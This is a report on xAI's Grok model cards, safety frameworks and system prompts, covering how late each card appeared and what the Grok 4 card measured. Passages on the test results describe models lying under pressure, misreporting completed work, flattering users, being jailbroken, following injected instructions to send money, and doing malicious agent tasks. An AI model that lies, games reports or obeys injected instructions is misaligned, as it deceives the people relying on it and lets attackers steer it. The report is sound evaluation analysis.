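# xAI's model cards, published system prompts and safety disclosure

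## The safety documents AI developers publish, and what xAI has released

xAI is the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that builds Grok, a family of large language models: programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then answer questions, write code and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The public meets Grok as a chatbot on the web, on phones and inside the social network X. Businesses mostly reach it through an API, a connection over which their own software sends requests to the model. Developers of the most capable models usually publish a report at release on what the model can do, which dangers they tested for and what they did about them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without such a report, an omission that Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, set against Musk's own long-standing warnings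 about AI. The report followed in August.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). The company took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Gizmodo (2026). On 4 October Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, which Reuters linked to President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" (*Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). Here, xAI means the company under all of these names.

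### Model cards and system cards

Model cards predate today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a short document giving its makers, its intended uses, the data behind it and its measured accuracy. The paper also called for separate accuracy figures for different groups, such as by age or skin type, because a good average can hide a model that works badly for some people. Its worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments, whereas today's cards deal with risks such as weapons and runaway systems.

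OpenAI did the most to spread the other name, "system card". It published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023, the first prominent example for a large language model. The word "system" marked a real difference, because users interact with a model only through the instructions, filters and usage rules that its operator has put around it, and the same model can be safe with one set of these and unsafe with another. In practice, developers have not kept the two names distinct. For example, the second paragraph of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins "In this model card".

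Model cards vary widely in how much they include. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), for a coding model, has fields for the architecture, number of parameters, input and output types, training dates, release date, and a link to a separate summary of the training data. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long. According to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, it includes capability benchmarks, safety evaluations, alignment testing, an assessment of the model's own welfare, and checks against Anthropic's safety policy. xAI's first card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), has seven pages before the references.

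Page counts are a poor guide to safety reporting, though. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is about forty pages long and states that its primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities of Grok 4.6 in quantitative and objective terms". Roughly two thirds of its results pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and the rest cover tests on cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks, refusals and honesty.

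Developers test a particular checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the version they serve can change while the name stays the same, so a card's results may not apply to the model in use. xAI specifies that its Grok 4.6 results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers an earlier coding model, is less exact. It reports misuse tests on the final checkpoint but weapons-related tests on a "near-release" one. The difference between the two checkpoints may be trivial, but readers can't verify that.

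xAI also has a habit of revising its model cards after publication. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, it reissued the card with corrected results on four tests, including those for self-harm and lying. A changelog at the front records the corrections, which is good practice, but two people quoting "the Grok 4.6 card" may be quoting different numbers.

### What the tests are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers generally run these tests with the safeguards off to measure the model's underlying knowledge. Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, the skill needed to fix a failed vaccine experiment would also help someone fix a failed attempt to make a pathogen. On the Virology Capabilities Test,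 a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, human experts score 22.1 percent. xAI reported 60 percent for Grok 4 through the API and 71 percent for the web version. It added that a high score shows "greater capability to enable weapons development, not necessarily increased risk".

The resulting risk depends on the safeguards, which developers test separately. They usually report the answer rate, which is how often the model answers requests it should refuse. xAI's later cards call this compliance. For Grok 4, xAI wrote thousands of requests with plainly criminal intent, translated them into several languages and had another model grade the replies. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The answer rate was 1 percent or less in every setting.

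xAI's judgement that Grok 4 presents a low overall risk rests on those two kinds of result taken together. The model has expert-level biological knowledge, and it almost never gives that knowledge to a person who asks with evident ill will. The argument is sound as far as the test requests resemble what real attackers would type. xAI built its test from requests "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes, and it instructs the model to refuse on the same criterion, because a model often cannot tell malice from curiosity. A patient attacker who hides the purpose, or who brings a better jailbreak than the developer tried, is a different problem. The company's partial answer is the input filter, a separate classifier that blocks certain requests before the model replies. On Grok Code Fast 1, for instance, xAI used filters to reject technical queries relevant to making biological and chemical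 weapons.

Model cards also cover a model's tendencies, and xAI has measured lying more regularly than any other. It uses MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The tester records the model's answer in a situation where a lie would be advantageous, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model "believes", and compares the two. The score is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it, so a sincere error does not count as lying. xAI reported Grok 4's score as a fraction, 0.43, and Grok Code Fast 1's as a percentage, 71.9, which means Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases and the coding model in about 72 percent.

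### How the framework, the card and the prompt fit together

While a model card describes one model, a safety framework is a standing policy for all of a developer's models. In it, the company names the severe harms it is guarding against, sets thresholds for them and commits to measures it will take when a model approaches a threshold. xAI's first was the Risk Management Framework (RMF) of 2025. xAI replaced it with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF), which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December 2025 and cites in the Grok 4.20 card. In both the Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 cards, xAI divides risks mainly into malicious use, where a person uses the model to cause harm, and loss of control, where the model acts against its operators' wishes.

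A system prompt is text that an operator places before a user's conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users normally do not see it. It can set a tone, describe the available tools or forbid subjects, and xAI also uses it to set out a good part of its safety policy.

xAI's approach to chemical weapons shows how its RMF, model card and system prompt connect. In the RMF, xAI identified critical steps in making such weapons, where a model's help would matter most. The model card reports that Grok 4, tested without safeguards, answered 83 percent of the chemistry questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons. Given that score, xAI deployed input filters against detailed help with the critical steps. It also added its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks to the system prompt. The refusal results in the card depend on that prompt, since xAI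 reported that the model refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included the policy.

xAI relies heavily on system prompts for safety. It described explicit instructions in the system prompt as its "primary safeguard" against lying and political bias in Grok 4. For Grok Code Fast 1, it also placed a fixed safety policy at the start of every conversation, before any system prompt from a business customer. It trained the model to rank this policy above the customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above the user's. Such training is slow to change, but an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes. Strictly speaking, the figures in a model card hold only for the prompt used during the test.

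In the Grok 4 model card, xAI points to a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the system prompts of "our consumer products". That phrase does not cover the API, which businesses use to build Grok into their own products.

### What xAI had promised before Grok 4

The most formal promise dates from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by AI companies at a summit in Seoul. The British government published them on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists xAI among the signatories, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

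The undertaking sets a deadline for a framework but does not mention model cards, let alone require one on the day of each release. In the seventh of its eight numbered paragraphs, the companies agree to public transparency about how they carry out the rest, with exceptions for security and commercial secrecy. Releasing a frontier model with no published test results arguably falls short of that. But the seventh paragraph specifies neither a form nor a date, so on the text alone the late Grok 4 card looks more like a breach of industry custom than of a specific pledge.

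xAI issued a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and began publishing Grok's system prompts in May, both before it released Grok 4.

On its undated *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now makes a broader promise: "We publish detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". The page mentions the "Frontier AI Framework", the name of the later framework, so the current wording probably dates from after the dispute. The promise is a fair standard for the models that came later, but not for the Grok 4 launch.

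### What xAI has published

After the cards for Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, xAI published two more in 2025, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for a cheaper and faster version of Grok 4, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The first card of 2026 was for Grok 4.20, in April. SpaceXAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July and revised it within a week. Axios, in *Scoop*, described Grok 4.5 as a tool for coding and agentic work more than a consumer chatbot.

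The law now requires some of this publishing. California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and xAI states in the FAIF that the framework complies with it. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI. The European Union's AI Act classes models such as Grok as general-purpose AI models and sets extra duties for the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk".

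The table lists no card for two models, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3*, a page in its cloud catalogue, refers customers to an xAI model card for details of risks and safeguards, so a card for that model presumably exists or did. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) repeats the company's claim that it set records on two benchmarks for blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. Readers can learn little from that claim without the scores, the test conditions and the number of legitimate requests the model also refused.

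The table covers language models and leaves out xAI's voice and image products. It uses the date on each document where there is one. Several of the 2025 cards have only a "last updated" date.

| Type | Document or model | Date | Publisher's name | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025; final version 2025 | xAI | Basis of the Grok 4 card |
| Framework and legal disclosure | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | xAI | Carries xAI's statement of compliance with SB 53 |
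| Prompt repository | Grok system prompts on GitHub | Since May 2025 | xAI | For consumer products, in xAI's description |
| Model card | Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | xAI | Model released in July |
| Model card | Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | xAI | Coding model |
| Model card | Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | xAI | |
| Model card | Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | xAI | |
| Model card | Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | xAI | Has the title "System Card" |
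| Model card | Grok 4.3 | No card found | – | Microsoft refers to one |
| Model card | Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | SpaceXAI | Revised 20 July |
| Model card | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | SpaceXAI | Revised 17 August |
| Model card | Grok 4.7 | No card found | – | Model released 21 September 2026 |

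## The late Grok 4 model card and the timing of later cards

A model card is most useful on the day the model comes out. A bank that wants to build Grok into its software has to judge the risks before it signs a contract, and outside researchers need to learn of any danger early enough to warn people. Checking whether a card arrived with its model means comparing the first day people outside the company could use the model with the day the card went online, and both dates are harder to establish than they seem.

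Developers often release a model to different customers on different days, for example to programmers first, then to chatbot users, then to Europe. A model card's delay is best measured from the first release open to the public, betas included, because outsiders are exposed to the model's faults from then on. The developer supplies the date on the card's cover without outside confirmation, and it may be the date of the latest revision or the day someone finished the file rather than posted it. A reliable news report that no card exists sets an earliest possible date for its publication, and a log of changes to the company's website can show almost to the hour when it appeared.

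### Six weeks without a card

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, the model was available immediately, and for $300 a month users could get a "heavy" version in which several agents work on a problem together. xAI presented many test results that night and claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level". The presenters did not mention the antisemitic posts that Grok had written the day before, and the company published no safety results.

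Criticism came within days, and the best-known critics worked for xAI's rivals. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak complained that xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluation. He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and he was unsure whether xAI had done any safety training. He compared it unfavourably with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because R1's users at least sometimes have to break its safeguards, even though doing so is easy. He also thought Grok's "companion mode" would deepen users' emotional dependence on the chatbot, but this is a complaint about product design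 that a model card would not have answered.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, focused more on the missing model card. He called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for additional safeguards. He also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on political subjects, including the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and that nobody had documented this behaviour. xAI confirmed it and explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the prompts and posted the details on GitHub, so it did disclose some safety information in July, but only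 about faults that the public had already seen.

Nolan, writing for *Fortune*, asked xAI whether a system card for Grok existed and whether the company would release one. xAI had not replied by the time the article appeared on 17 July. A one-sentence promise to publish a card in August would have weakened the criticism considerably.

The card is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the release, and its file name has the same date. "Last updated" leaves open the possibility of an earlier version, so the evidence shows only that there was no public card eight days after the launch and that there was one after 42. The longer figure is the best estimate of the gap, and even if the gap was somewhat shorter, people used Grok 4 for weeks before they could read about its dangers. In the card, xAI named biology as its "area of highest concern" and reported that it had added filters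 to block help with biological weapons. Marks had asked about both the concern and the filters, but in July nobody outside the company could know about either.

### Had xAI tested the model?

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and is a director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, replied on X that it was "false" to say that the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no details of the results.

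Hendrycks's reply addresses only part of the criticism. Marks had said that OpenAI and Google "have issues" but at least do something to assess safety before release and document what they find, and that "xAI does not". Hendrycks disputed that claim about xAI. His reply did not resolve Barak's complaint that there was no information or Marks's that there was no documentation, because both would stand even if xAI had tested the model thoroughly and kept the results private.

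He was in a good position to know, since he co-authored at least three of the benchmarks that xAI used in the August card, including the virology test and MASK. Like the critics, he also had a stake in the answer.

The August card partly supports Hendrycks. It reports results from dangerous-capability evaluations in biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, but doesn't date any of the tests. xAI could have run them before 9 July, as he implied, or in the six weeks after.

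The results on harmful requests are even less informative about the launch. xAI reported them for the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers", meaning customers in August, and did not say when it had added the refusal policy they depend on. In the card, xAI attributes a willingness to help with serious crime to "previous generations of Grok" and gives no figure for Grok 4 at launch. Al-Sibai mentions an anonymous researcher on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, who tested the chatbot in July and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". One anonymous tester's finding is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Barak reported and is compatible with the card's near-perfect scores if xAI strengthened the safeguards in between.

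Much of the disagreement comes from treating different failures as the same. A report is late when the developer tests the model before release but publishes the results afterwards. Outsiders lose time but can still check the work eventually. A report is missing when the developer never publishes it, so outsiders have to trust that the tests were sound. A missing test is worse than either, because the developer itself doesn't know what it is releasing. In an intermediate case, the developer releases a model, tests it afterwards and then publishes the results. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a late report unless the card gives the test dates.

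xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and the company's harshest critics suspected that it had not tested the model. The card published in August showed that xAI had tested the model by then, so Marks's claim no longer holds as a general description of the company. It is not known whether xAI finished testing before the public release, but the company could settle this by publishing the test dates.

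### The critics' employers, and their employers' record

Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post his criticism because he works for a competitor, and that his point was "not about competition". OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to the same customers as xAI, so their employees have some reason to notice a rival's faults sooner than their own company's. But anyone could check his central claim, that Grok 4 had no card, in a few minutes. Nolan, who works for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, reported the same thing, and Hendrycks did not dispute it.

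The critics' employment matters more when assessing their claims about other developers. Marks described safety documentation as a practice that other major developers follow, and Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that publish it. Practice that spring was less consistent than they suggested. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published a model card about three weeks later.

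These cases help xAI less than they seem to. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model did not advance the state of the art. It is debatable whether a developer should judge that, but xAI could not have given the same reason, having just presented Grok 4 as the most capable model in the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closer parallel, since it was also a flagship model in public use whose card came late. But Google's delay was about half as long as xAI's, and Google had published safety information about earlier models, whereas Nolan notes that xAI had released previous versions of Grok without any public safety testing either. In July 2025, outsiders therefore had no earlier card from which to infer what xAI normally tested.

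The comparison favours xAI in one respect, because xAI had promised less. In July 2023 several leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI never publicly joined that commitment. Google's promise was therefore more specific than the one xAI made in Seoul, and its conduct is harder to reconcile with what it had said. xAI had broken only with custom, and that custom was weaker than Marks suggested, since two leading developers had just ignored it. xAI's delay may still have done harm, because people deciding in July 2025 whether to rely on Grok 4 lacked the information in its model card, regardless of how slow Google had been.

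### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.7

After Grok 4, xAI had a format, a set of tests and people who had already produced a model card, so it had the means to publish later cards on time. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises a card for each frontier model but sets no deadline, so a card published two months after a model's release would still fulfil the promise.

The table gives the gap for each later model, counted from the first public use for which there is evidence.

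| Model | First public use | Date of card | Gap | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Card has only a "last updated" date; press confirmed no card on 17 July |
| Grok 4 Fast | By 20 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None visible | Card has only a "last updated" date |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 days | Some users may have had it earlier |
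| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 49 days | Release date comes from a newsletter |
| Grok 4.3 | By 27 May 2026 | No card found | Unknown | Cloud catalogues refer to a card |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | An independent log confirms both dates |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 days, at most 5 | Card's own date; one trade site reported no card |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Card exists, date unknown | Unknown | Cursor's launch page mentions the card |

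The next two cards, in the autumn of 2025, were prompt. The Grok 4 Fast card is dated 19 September, and Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was testing the model the next day. The Grok 4.1 card is dated 17 November, the same date given for the model's announcement in a copy of xAI's news list kept by Longterm Wiki. The announcement says the model is "now available to all users", so some users may have had it earlier. Developers often try a new model on a fraction of their users without telling anyone, and such tests can't be detected from these dates.

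Grok 4.20 has the longest gap in the table at 49 days, a week longer than the one that caused the outcry over Grok 4. The Creators AI's *Sonnet 4.6, Grok's 4 Agents, and Meta's Manus in Ads Manager* reports that Musk gave no launch date in advance and posted that the model was live on 17 February. xAI's Grok 4.20 card is dated 7 April. The 49-day figure is less certain than the others because it relies on a newsletter, and a better source could change it. If the February version counts as a beta, xAI could argue, as Google did about its "experimental" Gemini, that the clock should start at the full release. That argument is weak for a model in public use, because the beta label doesn't change how the model answers a request for help with a crime, which is what the card is supposed to measure. It is reasonable to test an early version and then a final one, but the developer could publish a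 short card for the early version and extend it later.

### Grok 4.5 launched without a card

Grok 4.5 has the best-documented gap. The company released it on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported that it was available that day in the company's coding tool Grok Build, its developer console and Cursor, a code editor whose makers had helped train the model. It was not yet available in the European Union.

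Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter written the next day, noted that xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 but not for Grok 4.5. It advised against using the new model for "any regulated workload that needs a model card to clear review". Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, found "no safety benchmarks of any kind". By contrast, Park wrote, OpenAI had published a detailed system card for GPT-5.6, released at almost the same time, with examples of the model claiming to have done work it had not done. The trade site Forkast labels Park a "Forkast mind", so the author may be an AI persona, but Handy AI's report supports Park's main point.

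Both reports were correct when they appeared but out of date within a week. The card's cover is dated 14 July, and this time an outside source supports the date. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the company's site, recorded the launch page on 8 July and the addition of Grok 4.5 to the list of model cards at 02:07 UTC on 15 July, which was still the evening of 14 July in California. Grok 4.5 therefore launched without a card, and xAI published one six days later.

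The same log shows that on 16 July xAI changed the date of its Grok 4.5 announcement to that day on the homepage, the news page and elsewhere on its website. The log doesn't include a reason, and there may be an innocent one, such as a wider release. But a reader who compares the new date with the one on the card would wrongly conclude that the safety report came out two days before the model.

The card has a similar but smaller problem. xAI revised it on 20 July and changed some of the numbers, but kept 14 July as the main date on the cover and put no changelog at the front. One of the changed numbers is Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, which SpaceXAI first reported as 85.3 percent and the revised card gives as 38.4 percent. The new figure is identical to the model's score on an unrelated database test one page earlier, so it looks like a copying error, and it matters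 little for safety.

Programmers got Grok 4.5 before most Grok users did. xAI wrote in the card that it would add the model to its consumer apps and to X "at a later date". The gap therefore mainly affected programmers and businesses. They are better able to run their own tests than the average chatbot user, but they were also giving Grok 4.5 more power, since xAI was selling it as an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself.

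### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the release of Grok 4.6 to 12 August, and Tech Dev Notes logged the announcement at 16:07 UTC that day. The model card is also dated 12 August. However, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) stated that xAI had shipped two models in a row without a card.

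Both could be right if the card went up some hours after the launch. The website log's summary entries do not show when the Grok 4.6 card appeared. Forkast is a weak source on this point. Its article mentions the site's earlier complaint about the missing Grok 4.5 card but not that the card had been online for a month, so the writer may not have looked at the list of cards. SpaceXAI corrected its Grok 4.6 card on 17 August, so a first version existed before then. The card was at most about five days late, and more likely it came out on launch day.

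Grok 4.7 has a model card, but the document is hard to find. On its launch page for the model, Cursor describes an "official model card" with capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations, but gives no date for it. Cursor also writes that the model is "available today", which suggests that it wrote the text for the launch on 21 September. Cursor could have added the link to the card later, so this is only a hint that the card was published promptly. Deutscher's launch-day report did not mention a card.

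The case of Grok 4.3 is even less clear. Google's cloud documentation gives 27 May 2026 as the model's release date on its service and points customers to a "model card" in Google's catalogue, which may be a safety report from xAI or just Google's own description of the product. If xAI never published a card for Grok 4.3, that would be a more serious lapse than any of the delays, because a model that Google was calling xAI's "latest flagship" would have no report.

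The gap between a model's launch and its card has not shrunk steadily over time, but it may depend on how big a step the model is. xAI published cards promptly for updates to existing models. Grok 4 Fast was a cheaper Grok 4, Grok 4.1's card reused the refusal test from the previous two cards, and Grok 4.6 extended Grok 4.5. The late cards were for bigger steps: Grok 4 itself, Grok 4.20 with its team of agents, and Grok 4.5, the first of a new family. A likely explanation is that xAI can update an existing card quickly but needs longer to write a new one, and doesn't delay the launch until the card is ready. Because xAI chooses its own release dates, the late cards reflect its priorities more than a shortage of time. The 2026 delays also raise a question under California's SB 53 that did not exist when Grok 4 came out.

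With so few models, this is only a guess. Grok 4.7 would be a good test because xAI built it on a new and larger base. The date of its model card would show whether the company now finishes the card before a major launch.

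## What the Grok 4 model card measured and left out

The Grok 4 card, which came out 42 days after the model, contains fifteen test results in three tables. The first table covers harmful requests, the second covers tendencies such as lying, and the third covers knowledge and skills that could help an attacker. Lower scores are better in the first two tables, while a higher score in the third means a more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, model. Nearly all the scores are fractions, but they are fractions of different things in different rows.

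xAI tested both the API and the web version, but it gives web scores for only six of the fifteen tests, although that is the version the public uses. The card has no results at all for the $300-a-month "heavy" version.

### Harmful requests

xAI's refusal test consists of requests with a plainly criminal purpose. xAI listed the crimes a month later, in the Grok 4 Fast card. They include child sexual exploitation, terrorism, hacking, making explosives or illegal drugs, attacks on infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-harm is not on the list. Barak had complained in July about advice on suicide methods, and xAI says its filters block self-harm requests, but the card has no score for them.

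Both versions scored 0.00. Because xAI rounded to two decimals, the true answer rate could be anything below 0.5%. xAI says only that it used "thousands" of queries. If it used 2,000, Grok 4 could have answered up to nine and still scored 0.00. The seriousness of those answers would depend on the crimes involved, and xAI gives no breakdown by crime.

The test was also smaller than the card indicates. xAI wrote that it had translated the requests into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Three months later, in the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that an error in the test settings had limited the results in its earlier cards to the English prompts. The Grok 4 card has no evidence on how the model handles criminal requests in the other five languages. It still has its August date and no correction. When xAI ran all six languages on Grok 4.1, that model answered 5 to 7 percent of the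 requests.

xAI then added jailbreaks to the same requests. With the jailbreak in the user's message, the API scored 0.00 and the web version 0.01. With the jailbreak in the system prompt, which API customers can write themselves, the score was 0.01. Web users cannot write a system prompt, so xAI skipped that test for them. On 2,000 queries, 0.01 would mean between 10 and 29 answers. xAI doesn't say which jailbreaks it used or how many it tried per request, so the low scores could mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak.

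A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0.00 on all of these measures. xAI states that Grok 4 refuses only requests with clear intent to do harm, but it reports no test on harmless requests to support this. By contrast, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

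The worst result in the first table is 0.14 on AgentHarm, which tests the model as an agent that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or email. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks (440 with variants) in eleven categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism. In one task, the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools are simulated. Most of the score comes from fixed checks, such as whether the agent emailed the right address, and an agent that completes part of a task gets partial credit.

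xAI calls its 0.14 an answer rate, which suggests that Grok 4 went along with about one malicious task in seven. If it is the benchmark's usual score with partial credit, the model may have started more tasks than that and finished fewer. Either way, Grok 4 did worse as an agent than in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw many models comply with malicious agent tasks in 2024 and suggested that safety training for chat may not fully carry over.

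xAI describes AgentHarm as a test with and without jailbreaks, but printed only the result without them. The missing half could look very different. In the 2024 tests Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5 percent without an attack, almost the same as Grok 4, and 68.7 percent once the researchers added a simple jailbreak template. Grok 4's system prompt warns it about jailbreaks, so it may have held up better.

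*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in the data an agent reads while working for an honest user. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, and the hidden instruction might be to send as much money as possible to another account. The score is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Grok 4 scored 0.02, which would be about 13 successful attacks on the benchmark's 629 cases.

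The low score is weaker evidence than it looks. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack but fails against an attacker who adapts, and xAI does not say which attacks it used. xAI also omits how many legitimate tasks Grok 4 completed, which matters because an agent that is bad at legitimate tasks often fails at the attacker's tasks too.

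### Lying, political bias and sycophancy

Grok 4 scored 0.43 on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying, which means it lied on about 430 of the 1,000 questions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, pressured models to lie by giving them tasks such as writing a press statement. To establish what a model believed, they asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They used another model to identify what each answer asserted.

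The other 57 percent of cases can include evasive answers, which do not count as lies, so Grok 4 was not necessarily honest in all of them. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. It agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time on a sample of 150 examples.

Grok 4's dishonesty rate of 0.43 on MASK was ordinary for early 2025. Ren and colleagues measured 63.0 percent for Grok 2, 44.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they tested those models without an instruction to be honest, whereas xAI had put one in Grok 4's system prompt and credits it with lowering the rate. xAI doesn't give the rate without the instruction. The effect can be large. On Grok 4 Fast, xAI cut the rate from 0.47 to 0.21 by adding a few sentences about truthfulness. The choice of prompt matters a good deal because xAI's framework sets a threshold for MASK.

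xAI wrote its own test of political bias. It asks mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compares the tone of the two answers and scores the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. Grok 4's average was 0.36. That could mean significant bias in 36 percent of the pairs and none in the rest, or some bias in 72 percent, or a mixture. The score records the size of the difference but not its direction, so readers can't tell which side Grok 4 favoured. A difference in tone isn't always bias, either: if the evidence supports one answer, a good model should sound surer of it.

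Outsiders cannot repeat the bias test because xAI has not published the questions, and the card gives no other model's score for comparison. xAI said it ran the test because a biased Grok could shape public debate on X, but it reports the result only for the API, not for the consumer version. The same is true of its results for lying and sycophancy.

Sycophancy here means giving up a right answer to agree with the user. xAI used a test from Anthropic in which the user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The score is the average relative fall in accuracy when the guess is included. Grok 4 scored 0.07, which means that a model that got 80 percent of the questions right without the guesses would get about 74 percent right with them. This is a good result, but the test is narrow and does not cover flattery or emotional dependence,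 which was Barak's worry about the companion mode.

### Knowledge and skills with the safeguards off

xAI ran the tests in the third table without safeguards, so the scores do not show what a customer would get.

MakeMeSay, a test from OpenAI, is a game between two models. Grok 4 had to get Grok 3 Mini, with its reasoning switched off, to say a secret codeword within 15 turns. Grok 4 couldn't use the word itself, and it lost if Grok 3 Mini guessed it. Grok 4 won 12 percent of the games, but xAI doesn't say how many the models played. The Grok 4.1 card lists this result as 13 percent without explanation. xAI is concerned about the manipulation of people at scale, and a word game against a chatbot is only distantly related to that.

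*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests knowledge with several thousand expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It covers subjects that border on dangerous knowledge but leaves out sensitive material so that the questions can be published safely. Through the API, Grok 4 scored 0.87 in biology, 0.83 in chemistry and 0.79 in hacking. The web version scored 0.88 in biology and 0.85 in chemistry. Human experts score 0.61 in biology and 0.43 in chemistry, according to baselines that xAI added in the Grok 4.1 card. These results show that Grok 4 knows the theory around biological and chemical weapons, but someone trying to build one would also need practical help.

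BioLP-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test come closer to that. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find and correct mistakes in common laboratory protocols, and another model grades its answers. Grok 4 scored 47 percent through the API and 44 percent on the web, while human experts scored 38.4 percent.

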